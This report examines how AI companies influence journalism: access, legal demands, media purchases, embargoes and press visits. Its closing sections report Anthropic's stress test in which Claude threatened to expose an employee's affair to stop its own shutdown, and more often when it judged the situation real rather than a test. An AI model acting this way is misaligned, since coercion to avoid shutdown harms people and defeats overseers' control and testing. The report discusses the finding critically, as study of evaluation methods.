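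Amodei's complaint about the headline was fair, since free will is much more than some decision-making power. But the article's main claim was about what people inside Anthropic think, and a chief executive can't refute that by stating his own beliefs. He also left some of his earlier remarks unexplained. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported two of them alongside his denial. In a New York Times interview in February, he had said of decisions on which lives and safety depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders who give orders to humans. His distinction between tasks and government could explain the first remark. The second was a prediction, which doesn't show that he wanted it to happen.

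Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only a week earlier, so it had commercial as well as principled reasons to answer quickly. Because Amodei replied in public, readers could compare the article, the denial and the old interviews, but they could not check what employees had told Axios.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

Readers get no such chance when a company complains privately to an editor. On 15 October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays journalists to spend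 several months covering AI in established newsrooms. NBC's story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and is one of Tarbell's funders.

NBC kept the story and added a note disclosing that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) first made public, in December, that OpenAI had prompted the note. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Tani's own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

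Tarbell says it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, said Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. People at NBC, Bloomberg and the parent company of The Verge, all of which have hosted fellows, told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Tani noted that some fellows' stories had been positive about AI and others had criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic.

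Critics answer that a funder can influence coverage without editing any articles. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on education and technology, argued that Tarbell had already exercised its influence when it chose the fellows. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not for ideology, but its recruitment and fundraising texts suggest a point of view. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, by an employee writing as sawyer (2025), described the fellowship's aim as building a community of journalists who will hold AI companies accountable and "shape how the world understands transformative AI". The organisation's funding appeal on Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, listed journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years among the problems with current coverage.

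Even if the firewall works as described and stops donors from changing a story, they can still affect which subjects get a reporter. A newsroom with a free extra journalist who is interested in AI risk will probably publish more about AI risk, even if every article is fair. Similarly, a developer can report a test honestly but still choose which test to run. Tani called the fellows' work interesting and newsworthy, but suggested that editors think twice before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view.

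The money in this case was fairly remote from the story. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) says the institute's $150,000 grant was for Tarbell's grants to established journalists, which are separate from the fellowships. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ten other funders, including Coefficient Giving, the foundation set up to manage the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Even so, readers of a story about a dispute between OpenAI and its critics would want to know that one of those critics helps fund the reporter's employer. NBC should have told them from the start, and OpenAI was right to point out the omission.

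By Tani's account, OpenAI was frustrated with the reporter's funding, not the reporting. The source of a reporter's salary doesn't affect whether seven nonprofits received subpoenas. The nonprofits could prove they had by producing the subpoenas, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had publicly defended. Complaining about the funding shifted the argument from what OpenAI had done to why someone had written about it. It also gave editors elsewhere a reason to avoid Tarbell fellows, however good their work. A company can intend both to get the funding disclosed and to deter editors, or it can intend only the disclosure and deter editors anyway. NBC's response was proportionate because it told readers about the funding without withdrawing accurate reporting.

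### Cutting off critical reporters

If an article stands, the company can stop talking to its author. It can do this without announcing it, by returning calls late or leaving the reporter off the list for embargoed briefings and exclusives. In the survey by Call and colleagues, almost 22% of financial journalists said they were very likely to lose access to a company's management after writing an unfavourable article about it. Occasionally a company cuts off access openly. Talking Biz News' *Business journalism is screwed if CEOs can deny they talked* recalls a 2017 case in which Disney barred Los Angeles Times reporters from advance screenings of its films because it disliked the paper's coverage of its dealings with the city of Anaheim. Disney lifted the ban within days, after critics at other outlets threatened a boycott.

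Quietly withdrawing access from a journalist is harder to organise against, and it appears to work. *Avoiding Bad Press* (2011), by James Westphal and David Deephouse, used a large survey on relations between chief executives and journalists. It found that chief executives retaliated against negative reports by limiting or cutting off communication with the journalist responsible, and that this deterred other journalists from writing negatively about the company. It also found that chief executives whose companies had disclosed weak earnings flattered journalists and did them favours, and that those journalists then wrote more positively about the company.

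*Persona Non Grata?* (Shani and Westphal, 2016) studied how chief executives punished journalists who had written negatively about the leadership and strategy of another company. Executives were especially likely to distance themselves from a journalist if they were friends with the criticised chief executive, resembled that person demographically, or identified with them as a fellow member of the corporate elite. Since many chief executives have at least one of these ties, a critical journalist tended to lose contact with several of them at once.

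The researchers also tracked the tone of the journalists' later articles. They found that distancing had "a powerful influence" on how favourably the journalists wrote about leadership and strategy at every company they covered, including those that had not snubbed them. The strength of the effect depended on whether the journalist was early or late in their career.

Researchers can't randomly assign executives to snub reporters, so studies like these can't entirely separate the effect of a snub from other changes in a journalist's work. Social ties also work differently in AI, where a reporter covering the leading developers has only a handful of companies to call and losing two or three of them would badly hurt their reporting. But the heads of those companies are rivals, and in the Axios dispute Anthropic's competitors were on the other side. An executive at one lab may gladly talk to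 a journalist whom another lab has frozen out. That gives AI reporters some protection on stories about a single company, but much less on stories that embarrass the whole industry.

### Legal demands

The subpoenas that NBC reported came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The nonprofits said the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received one at home. Futurism quoted Johnston telling an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. OpenAI also demanded the group's communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

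Kwon explained OpenAI's subpoenas in a reply to another recipient, Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. He said that Encode had become part of the wider case by siding with Musk early on, and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode, that sending a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

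If Musk were secretly paying for a campaign against a company he was suing, OpenAI would be entitled to find out, and courts let parties seek documents from outsiders for such purposes. The breadth of the requests is harder to justify. OpenAI could have tested its theory directly by asking whether Musk had funded or directed a group. Demanding the group's conversations with reporters and former employees affects people who may have nothing to do with Musk. Anyone thinking of giving a watchdog or a journalist information about OpenAI now has to consider that OpenAI's lawyers may read the exchange, which would discourage sources even if OpenAI never meant to intimidate them. The subpoenas were still unsettling nonprofit leaders months later, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

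Companies sometimes take legal action against journalists directly, though courts often side with the journalists. In 2018 the tyre maker Goodyear asked an Arizona judge to stop a reporter at the car website Jalopnik from publishing documents about tyre failures, and the judge refused. A small nonprofit without a lawyer on staff is easier to burden with legal demands, and its records may reveal a journalist's sources just as well.

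### Buying the show

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, a three-hour live weekday talk show about technology and business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) called the purchase unusual because OpenAI had mostly bought companies to recruit their staff. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that the "standard communications playbook" did not suit the company. She promised that TBPN would stay editorially independent, choosing its own guests and running its own programmes.

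The same message placed the show in OpenAI's strategy organisation, under Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Simo also wanted the TBPN team to help with communications and marketing outside the show. These roles conflict, because the hosts are supposed to question OpenAI and its rivals on air as independent commentators while advising OpenAI off air on how to present its products. They could do both in good faith and still grow less curious about OpenAI's failures, as people often do when they are trying to help their employer.

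The sale also changed the show's finances. TBPN was profitable, expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped for $15 million in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. OpenAI planned to wind the advertising down, so a show that might once have survived an angry sponsor now depends on its owner for its budget. John Coogan, one of the two hosts, said that they could say whatever they wanted because they were live and didn't "need to run anything through anyone". Broadcasting live protects against an executive cutting a sentence, but it doesn't protect the choice of subjects or the next year's funding. The show was not entirely independent of OpenAI even before the sale, since Sam Altman had invested in Coogan's first company and had known him for about 13 years.

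Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Even if he is right, the audience may miss hearing from OpenAI's competitors, who may stop coming on the show. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella appeared before the sale, and Axios wrote that it was unclear whether the show could still attract OpenAI's rivals.

Jonathan Hunt, who runs media at the software company HubSpot, defended such purchases in *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* (Hunt, 2026). He argued that if the owner protects quality and hires people who know the business, "the ownership structure is irrelevant", because audiences care whether they trust the hosts. HubSpot owns several media brands, so Hunt was also defending his employer's strategy. His argument does more to explain why buying a show works than why viewers should be comfortable with it. The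 experiments on misleading truths described earlier found that people went on trusting those who misled them until someone revealed the facts, so an audience's trust is weak evidence that the owner has no influence. Hunt acknowledged that the conflict of interest is a valid concern and that the purchase puts OpenAI closer to where people form their opinions.

If readers should know that a critic of OpenAI partly funds the organisation that pays a reporter, as OpenAI's complaint to NBC suggests, then viewers should know that OpenAI owns TBPN whenever the show covers OpenAI, a competitor or AI regulation. TBPN's connection is far closer, since OpenAI has replaced a range of advertisers and can dismiss the hosts. OpenAI announced the purchase, but someone who sees a short clip on social media may never have heard of it.

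### Where monitoring becomes surveillance

In 2005 and 2006, Patricia Dunn, chairwoman of the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard, wanted to know which director was leaking boardroom discussions to the press. Investigators working for the company obtained the private phone records of directors and nine journalists by impersonating them to phone companies, a practice called pretexting. The investigators also posed as a disgruntled employee and emailed a reporter at the technology site CNET a file with hidden tracking software, hoping to learn who she forwarded it to.

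The scandal broke in September 2006, and Dunn resigned that month. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case with California's attorney general. Congress then made it a federal crime to obtain phone records under false pretenses. California also brought criminal charges against Dunn, which a judge dismissed in 2007.

Companies ordinarily monitor what journalists publish. Hewlett-Packard wanted to know whom journalists talked to, and its investigators lied to find out. A company may search its own records for leaks and compile every article a reporter has written, but it has no right to search the reporter's phone or inbox. Some commercial tools come closer to doing that than a press digest does. For example, some let a publicist see when a journalist opened an email, usually without asking the journalist. This is a mild form of the technique that Hewlett-Packard's investigators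 tried on CNET.

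## How do briefings and early access shape what journalists write?

Most companies influence reporters by giving them information and access rather than by tracking them. Before releasing a new model, an AI company often lets a few journalists read a safety document, try the model or interview a senior researcher. The company gets an article that is ready on launch day, and the reporter gets facts that competitors lack. Both know that the company will choose whom to call again when it launches another model in a few months.

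### A launch from the reporter's side

The company chooses which reporters get early access, usually from those who already cover AI for outlets it wants to reach. If it gives the material to a dozen of them under embargo, they all publish at the same time and nobody has a scoop. An exclusive gives one outlet the story to itself for at least a few hours. That is worth more to a reporter, who therefore has more to lose by annoying the company.

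For a story about risk, the most valuable access a developer can offer a reporter is usually an interview with someone who ran or supervised the safety tests. The reporter can ask what the tests found and press for details, but will rarely see the raw results.

The reporter then needs an outside expert to judge whether the claims are plausible, and the embargo makes this harder. It normally covers the documents, so the reporter can't forward them to a biologist without the company's consent. Under a "close-hold" embargo, journalists agree not to seek any outside comment until it lifts. Even when the company allows outside comment, an expert who has spent an afternoon with a summary and has never used the model can say little about that model in particular.

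After a launch, experts can read everything the company has published, but by then the story is old. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said that being even a day late can hurt a story. She thought AI coverage lacked follow-up, such as reporting on whether a product worked and whether anyone adopted it.

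### TIME's exclusive on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had scheduled a livestream for 9:30 a.m. Pacific time on Thursday 22 May 2025. Earlier that morning, TIME published an article about the model Anthropic was about to announce, then took it down. Roush (2025), in *Time magazine publishes embargoed tech article*, described it as embargoed news published early. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the restored article carried a time stamp of 6:45 a.m. Pacific but reappeared only around 9:45, when Anthropic also released the model. 6:45 a.m. in California is 9:45 a.m. in New York, so someone had probably confused the time zones.

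In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported that Claude Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on making biological weapons. His source was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. "You could try to synthesize something like COVID," Kaplan told TIME, adding that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. Anthropic was therefore releasing the model under "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. Kaplan said Anthropic did not know whether the model was dangerous but could not rule it out.

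Kaplan had spoken to TIME earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finalising its safeguards, so Perrigo had more time than a reporter who first sees the news on launch day. Even so, Kaplan is the only named source in the article. The critics are anonymous and discuss whether companies will keep voluntary promises, not whether the biological tests were any good. Perrigo reported that Anthropic had compared novices using Claude with novices using Google or older models, and that biosecurity experts had graded the results. Kaplan called Claude's performance "significantly greater", but Perrigo did not report how many novices took part, what they had to do or how much better those using Claude did.

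Outsiders could start checking such claims after the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on the model, covers tests for dangerous abilities, deceptive shortcuts and misaligned behaviour, and assesses the model's welfare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later drew on it to ask whether companies' biological tests measure the risk of bioweapons at all. Epoch AI found that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between models. This does not refute Kaplan, who was talking about trials with people, but readers of the first day's news would have wanted someone to ask this kind of question.

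For those few hours, outlets outside the embargo could either repeat TIME's account or wait for Anthropic's. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that social media users had been expecting a new Claude model, that TIME seemed to have confirmed it by accident, and that the model might help novices create bioweapons. It had almost nothing on the model's size, price or benchmark scores, and told readers to wait for Anthropic or another leak. According to Roush, VentureBeat at first reproduced a copy of TIME's text that someone had posted on the news app NewsBreak, "in the interest of transparency". The article on its site no longer includes the copy.

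Obsolete took a third option and looked at something else, publishing a critical story the same day based largely on old documents. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that tie stronger models to stronger safeguards, Anthropic had promised to define Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete reported that the company had now reached Level 3 without publicly defining Level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that Anthropic had revised the policy in October 2024.

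Perrigo wrote that Anthropic had so far kept to its policy. This may well have been true of the policy then in force, and Perrigo also warned that companies could change or abandon such policies at will. But TIME's readers did not learn that Anthropic had already dropped part of an earlier promise. The difference between the two stories may come from the reporters' interests as much as from their access. Obsolete's author also disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, which has invested in Anthropic, so both writers had some connection to the company.

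### What readers gain from early access

Without the interview, readers might have learned about Kaplan's concern only from the company's announcement, which Obsolete described as stressing that the new safeguards were "precautionary and provisional". Kaplan's comparison with COVID was more vivid, and Perrigo also got him to discuss limits that a press release might have played down. For example, Anthropic judged itself still vulnerable to theft of the model by a nation-state, and Kaplan would not claim the safeguards were impossible to get round.

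Briefings can also prevent mistakes. After Obsolete published its story, Anthropic pointed out that its current policy does set thresholds for abilities that would require Level 4. Obsolete added this and narrowed its criticism to the "warning sign evaluations" that the 2023 policy had also promised. A conversation before publication might have settled the point sooner. The narrower criticism was stronger because Anthropic had been able to respond.

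Embargoes give reporters time to read, which matters when a company publishes a long technical report on the same day as a product. Without early copies, the first articles would come from the reporters who skimmed the report fastest. The benefit depends on what the company sends. A week with the full safety report can improve an article a great deal, but early access to only a press release mostly helps the company.

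Reporters with access also publish things that companies dislike, sometimes much later. In 2024, TIME reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that an independent trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by that November. Anthropic had cooperated with TIME's report, and a year later Obsolete used it to check whether the company had kept its word, pointing out that its website listed only four directors.

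### Does access make reporters kinder?

Companies seldom need to ask for gentle coverage. A reporter who has just had an exclusive knows that the next one could go elsewhere, especially after a critical article, and might leave out a skeptical paragraph without being asked. Companies can also do without reporters more easily than they once could. According to the newsletter in which Dowling defended press scrutiny, "going direct", or publishing without journalists, is often the default.

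Reporters also have reasons to resist this. They want readers, prizes and the respect of colleagues, and an article that reads like an advertisement brings them none of these. The best evidence on how reporters balance these motives comes from business journalism.

*Avoiding Bad Press* linked kinder coverage to chief executives' favours and to their snubs of critical reporters. Westphal, Park and colleagues (2012) reused its measures in *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press*, which gives a sense of how strong these links are. They invited 800 chief executives of large and mid-sized American companies, and 367 agreed to take part. Between 1999 and 2007 they surveyed these executives, and up to three journalists per company, around every quarterly earnings announcement. About 42% of the journalists responded. Three people then counted the negative statements about each company's leadership in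 the journalists' articles, which gave 13,545 observations of a journalist covering a company.

Flattery and favours were only background variables in this second study, but its published coefficients imply modest differences in coverage. When a company's earnings had fallen short of forecasts, journalists whom the chief executive had courted one standard deviation more than average made about 6% fewer negative statements about its leadership. Journalists who were one standard deviation more aware that colleagues could not get through to the chief executive made about 3% fewer. The study controlled for how negative each journalist had been over the previous two years, but executives may court journalists who are already warming to them, so these figures are better read as associations than as effects of the executives' behaviour.

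The 2012 study mainly examined praise from other companies' chief executives, which seemed to work better than praise from the company itself. Westphal and colleagues reported that four extra favourable remarks by outsiders went with 74% fewer negative statements, but the coefficient in their regression implies a drop of only about 10%, so the size of the drop is doubtful. The source may matter because journalists see praise of one's own company as more self-serving. In the survey, 83% of journalists considered it somewhat or extremely self-serving when executives or their staff praised their own company, while 92% considered praise of another company only slightly self-serving or not at all. An AI company may therefore achieve more by putting a reporter in touch with an enthusiastic early customer than through its own spokesperson.

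Journalists also court executives. Of the chief executives who remembered how they learned of a colleague's praise, 43% heard about it from the journalist. The researchers saw this partly as indirect flattery and partly as a way for journalists to signal that other leaders trusted them.

*News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu, 2024) provides stronger evidence that the relationship itself changes the coverage. Xu collected *Wall Street Journal* and *Financial Times* articles about mergers from 1997 to 2016, and counted a reporter as having a working relationship with a company if the reporter had written several exclusives about it in the past year. Both newspapers often covered the same merger, so Xu could compare a connected reporter's article with another reporter's article about the same deal, which rules out the quality of the deal as an explanation for any difference.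 Connected reporters used about 37% fewer negative words than the other reporters.

Better information does not seem to explain why connected reporters wrote more favorably. The buyer's share price rose more on the day a connected reporter's article appeared, but the extra gain faded over about 40 trading days. It should have lasted if the reporters had known more. The connected articles also contained fewer figures and about 10% more vague or uncertain wording, which is not what one would expect from better-informed reporters.

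Companies may give exclusives to reporters who were already friendly. To address this, Xu looked at when reporters changed jobs. If a company's favoured reporter leaves the newspaper shortly before a merger, the company loses that coverage for a reason that almost certainly has nothing to do with the merger. Xu still found favouritism in this analysis. The test is imperfect because a newcomer could write differently for other reasons, such as knowing less about the company, but it is much closer to an experiment than a survey.

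Counting negative words makes sense for mergers, where companies want cheerful coverage, but it could mislead for AI, because an AI company may want an article about its caution. TIME's exclusive was full of frightening words that came from Anthropic's own chief scientist. A reporter who favoured an AI company would accept its account of the danger, whether alarming or soothing. Researchers could test for this with the same design, because many outlets cover a major AI launch on the same day and only some have had early access.

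Xu also found that connected journalists were 11% more likely to leave for a job outside journalism, and 17% more likely to join a company in the industry they had connections with. Some of them may have wanted a future job as well as their next exclusive, and the study can't separate these motives.

### Whose voices appear in AI news

Studies of AI coverage have mostly counted who gets quoted and what prompts the articles. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises the older ones. Researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI in 2018 were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A Canadian team found that established media included few critical voices and tended to treat AI as business news instead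 of science. A later review of 30 studies from various countries also found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant.

These studies mostly predate ChatGPT, and more recent commentary describes similar habits without measuring them. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told SAN that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and that they focus on big releases while underestimating the effects AI already has. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* blamed social media for a "swarming effect", in which journalists all cover what their feeds are discussing. He also defended asking executives about their grand predictions, arguing that reporters can hardly ignore a company that expects its product to put most people out of work.

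Nielsen reports the opposite complaint from many technologists, who consider the coverage relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented an "AI panic" in which claims about extinction crowd out discussion of present harms such as discrimination. Nielsen thinks the research as a whole supports the first group of critics, but both groups could be right, because industry can be the source of both flattering and alarming news. For example, a researcher would count TIME's article as industry-sourced but would probably rate its tone as negative.

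A reporter covering a new product would naturally quote the company that made it, even without an early briefing, so a high share of industry sources doesn't prove that briefings caused it. The counts show how much of the news starts with companies, but only a comparison like Xu's could show how much access changes how reporters cover that news.

### From the news to a risk assessment

Some people who assess AI risk use news coverage as data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures, relies heavily on newspaper articles, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, argue that news coverage can correct a weakness in developers' own assessments, which may concentrate on risks that are easy to fix. They consider journalists structurally more independent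 than developers and more likely to hear from people whom an AI system has harmed.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined whether news coverage of AI's harms is the same everywhere. The researchers gathered 31,252 English-language articles that mentioned AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise the negative effects. On 300 articles the researchers had labelled themselves, it scored 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement. They then sorted the harms into the categories of the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

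Social, economic and environmental harms received the most attention overall, but much less in India and Israel than in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harms. Both sometimes described the risks in politicised language. Allaham and colleagues conclude that risk assessors, policymakers and outside auditors should allow for an outlet's country and politics when they use news as a supplementary source. Someone who read only right-leaning American outlets, for instance, might conclude that misuse was the public's main concern.

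The ranking also depends on how researchers divide up the risks. Allaham and colleagues treated environmental risk as a separate category in their 27-country study, which covered the same period, and it ranked last of six, just behind existential risk. The later study combined environmental risk with social and economic harm, and the combined category ranked first. An assessor who used either ranking to decide what to test would need to know which categories the researchers used.

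The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls. The sample therefore probably includes few articles from subscription newspapers like the two in Xu's study. This matters for early access because companies often give exclusives to such outlets.

Adjusting for country and politics would still not account for the influence of the companies' own briefings. Suppose 30 outlets cover one launch at which a company warns about bioweapons, while 20 others each report a different case of fraud with AI-generated voices. Bioweapons lead 30 to 20 if an assessor counts articles, but fraud leads 20 to 1 if the assessor counts separate origins. Neither count measures how likely a bioweapon is, but the article count rises whenever the company briefs more reporters. An assessor can reduce the problem by tracing each article to its original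 source and treating 30 accounts of one announcement as a single piece of evidence.

Journalists' independence is most useful when they find the facts themselves. Allaham and colleagues cite a child benefits scandal in the Netherlands and a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Reporters did not get either story from a company briefing. Incident databases handle repeated coverage fairly well because they group articles by event. The researchers used one set of 2,724 articles about 529 incidents, or roughly five per incident. But the databases can't list events that no reporter heard about. If a model misbehaves in a company's internal tests, the public may learn of it only if the company publishes the result or an employee leaks it.

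## What do organised press visits add, and what do they leave out?

A briefing gives a reporter only the company's words and documents. On a visit, the reporter can also look at a building, watch a demonstration and talk to staff. But the company still decides most of what the reporter sees, because it chooses the site, the date, the route, the staff who answer questions and the task the model performs. It may also restrict photographs and quotation, and some companies pay for flights and hotels.

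### What a visitor can check

Suppose an engineer shows a visiting reporter a recording of an AI agent fixing a faulty program. The reporter can accurately report what the engineer said and that the agent fixed the program once. The recording does not show how often the agent fails. If it succeeds 30% of the time and the company records five attempts, the company has an 83% chance of getting at least one success to show. The reporter also can't see how the agent behaves when nobody is watching, or hear what the engineer would say without a press officer in the room.

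Reporters may not be allowed to publish even what they hear on a visit. In May 2026 OpenAI invited a technology journalist to an off-the-record seminar, whose content guests could not publish, at its San Francisco headquarters. *I went inside OpenAI’s secretive San Francisco headquarters* (Smith, 2026) describes a self-playing piano, a giant papier-mâché frog and trays of toothbrushes in the bathrooms, but nothing taught at the seminar. The best material came from the time before the seminar, when guests could wander around but not take photographs. Smith, who had once accused the company of lobotomising ChatGPT, took the invitation as a sign that OpenAI wanted to become less closed.

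Longer visits reveal more, especially if the reporter also talks to people the company did not choose. Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 for an MIT Technology Review profile. Hao told The Nerve that the organisation portrayed itself at the time as open, transparent and welcoming. Hao also interviewed current and former employees, and the published profile described a secretive organisation preoccupied with its image. OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years, according to The Nation (2025). When Hao was writing a book about the company, its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters.

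### Abilene, September 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. By autumn some people suspected it had stalled. On 23 September the companies invited reporters and politicians to the first site, in Abilene, Texas. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, called the day a "carefully crafted media showcase". Police escorted the journalists to the half-built complex, where guides took them through halls of Nvidia chips and Sam Altman answered questions.

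The visit settled the question that had prompted it, and Oreskovic (2025) correctly concluded that the project was "anything but dead". One building was running, a second was nearly complete, and more than 6,000 people were commuting to the site every day, all of which would be very hard for a company to fake.

The companies also announced plans that visitors could not see, and press coverage left out some qualifications. Goldman wrote that an expansion at Abilene "will draw 600 megawatts", but *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026) later described it as a "potential" expansion. OpenAI (2025) announced that it was ahead of schedule to "secure" the full 10 gigawatts by the end of the year, which could mean signing contracts. Goldman's article described this as a promise to "reach" the target.

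In March 2026 Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion of the Abilene site after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". But Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* noted that Oracle's statement did not address whether the expansion lease had fallen through, and an OpenAI executive said the company had considered expanding the site and chosen other locations. The original eight buildings were still on schedule, although winter weather had disrupted cooling and shut several of them for days. Reporters had toured the original project but had only heard about the expansion.

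The companies' environmental claims were harder to check. Abilene's reservoirs were half empty that week. Oracle told reporters that, after an initial fill, each building would need only 12,000 gallons of water a year because the cooling system recirculates it. That comes to 96,000 gallons for all eight buildings, slightly less than a typical American household uses in a year. The figure may be right, but a visitor would need a year of meter readings to confirm it. It also leaves out the water used to generate the site's electricity, as Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, pointed out in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI and Oracle show off Stargate AI data centre in Texas* (2025), an Associated Press report.

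The companies described the site's new gas plant as backup power. EnergyNow (2025), an account based partly on a visit that March, had said its purpose was to get the data centre running sooner. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found permit documents for turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, or 40% of the 900 megawatts the complex needs. Permits show how much power the turbines can produce, not how often they run, so they don't prove the backup claim false. But they give reporters a good question to ask, and anyone can read them without an invitation.

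The Associated Press report also shows that a press trip can produce more than the host planned. It quotes Arlene Mendler, who has lived across the road from the site for 33 years and now puts up with constant construction noise and bright lights. The project was essentially settled by the time she heard about it. The mayor praised the economic boost but admitted that residents had mixed feelings about the water and energy the project would use. A reporter who only took the tour would have missed most of this.

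### Anthropic on *60 Minutes*, November 2025

Visitors to an AI laboratory have less to look at than visitors to a data centre, because the risks lie in how a model behaves. In November 2025 CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast correspondent Anderson Cooper's visit to Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic showed failures as well as successes. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a test in which Claude ran the email account of a fictional company. Claude learned that an employee, Kyle, was having an affair and that only he could stop the company from shutting Claude down. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

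CBS told viewers that the blackmail scenario came from an "extreme stress test" that left Claude few options, but did not mention how much work the researchers had put into finding it. One of them, Aengus Lynch, described "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* Lynch added that the same prompts then produced blackmail in every other leading model, so the result was not specific to Claude. But a scenario that took hundreds of attempts to find doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

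Anthropic also told CBS that it had made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when re-tested. CBS properly attributed the claim to the company, but to judge it, an outsider would want to know how many times Anthropic repeated the test and whether the newer model recognised it as a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and under 7% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. A model could therefore pass the second test because it had learned to spot such scenarios, while its behaviour elsewhere changed little. Anthropic published its code so that others could repeat the experiments, which allows more outside scrutiny than a press visit does.

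Some of what Cooper heard was interpretation. Anthropic's researchers identified some patterns of activity inside Claude as panic when the model learned of the shutdown. Television viewers had no way to judge whether "panic" was a good name for those patterns.

Cooper still criticised the company after the visit. Three months later, on CNN (2026), Cooper reported that Anthropic was "ditching its core safety promise" for standards the company called non-binding, and suggested that it had benefited from its reputation for caution before stepping away from some of its standards. A source close to the matter told CNN that the change was unrelated to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

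### The same shop in someone else's office

*60 Minutes* also filmed a snack shop that Claudius, a version of Claude, ran in Anthropic's offices, finding suppliers, setting prices and taking orders by chat. Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models, admitted to Cooper that Claudius had lost quite a bit of money because employees kept scamming it. To fix this, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Graham's team and its partner, Andon Labs, created a second AI called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and negotiated prices with Claudius.

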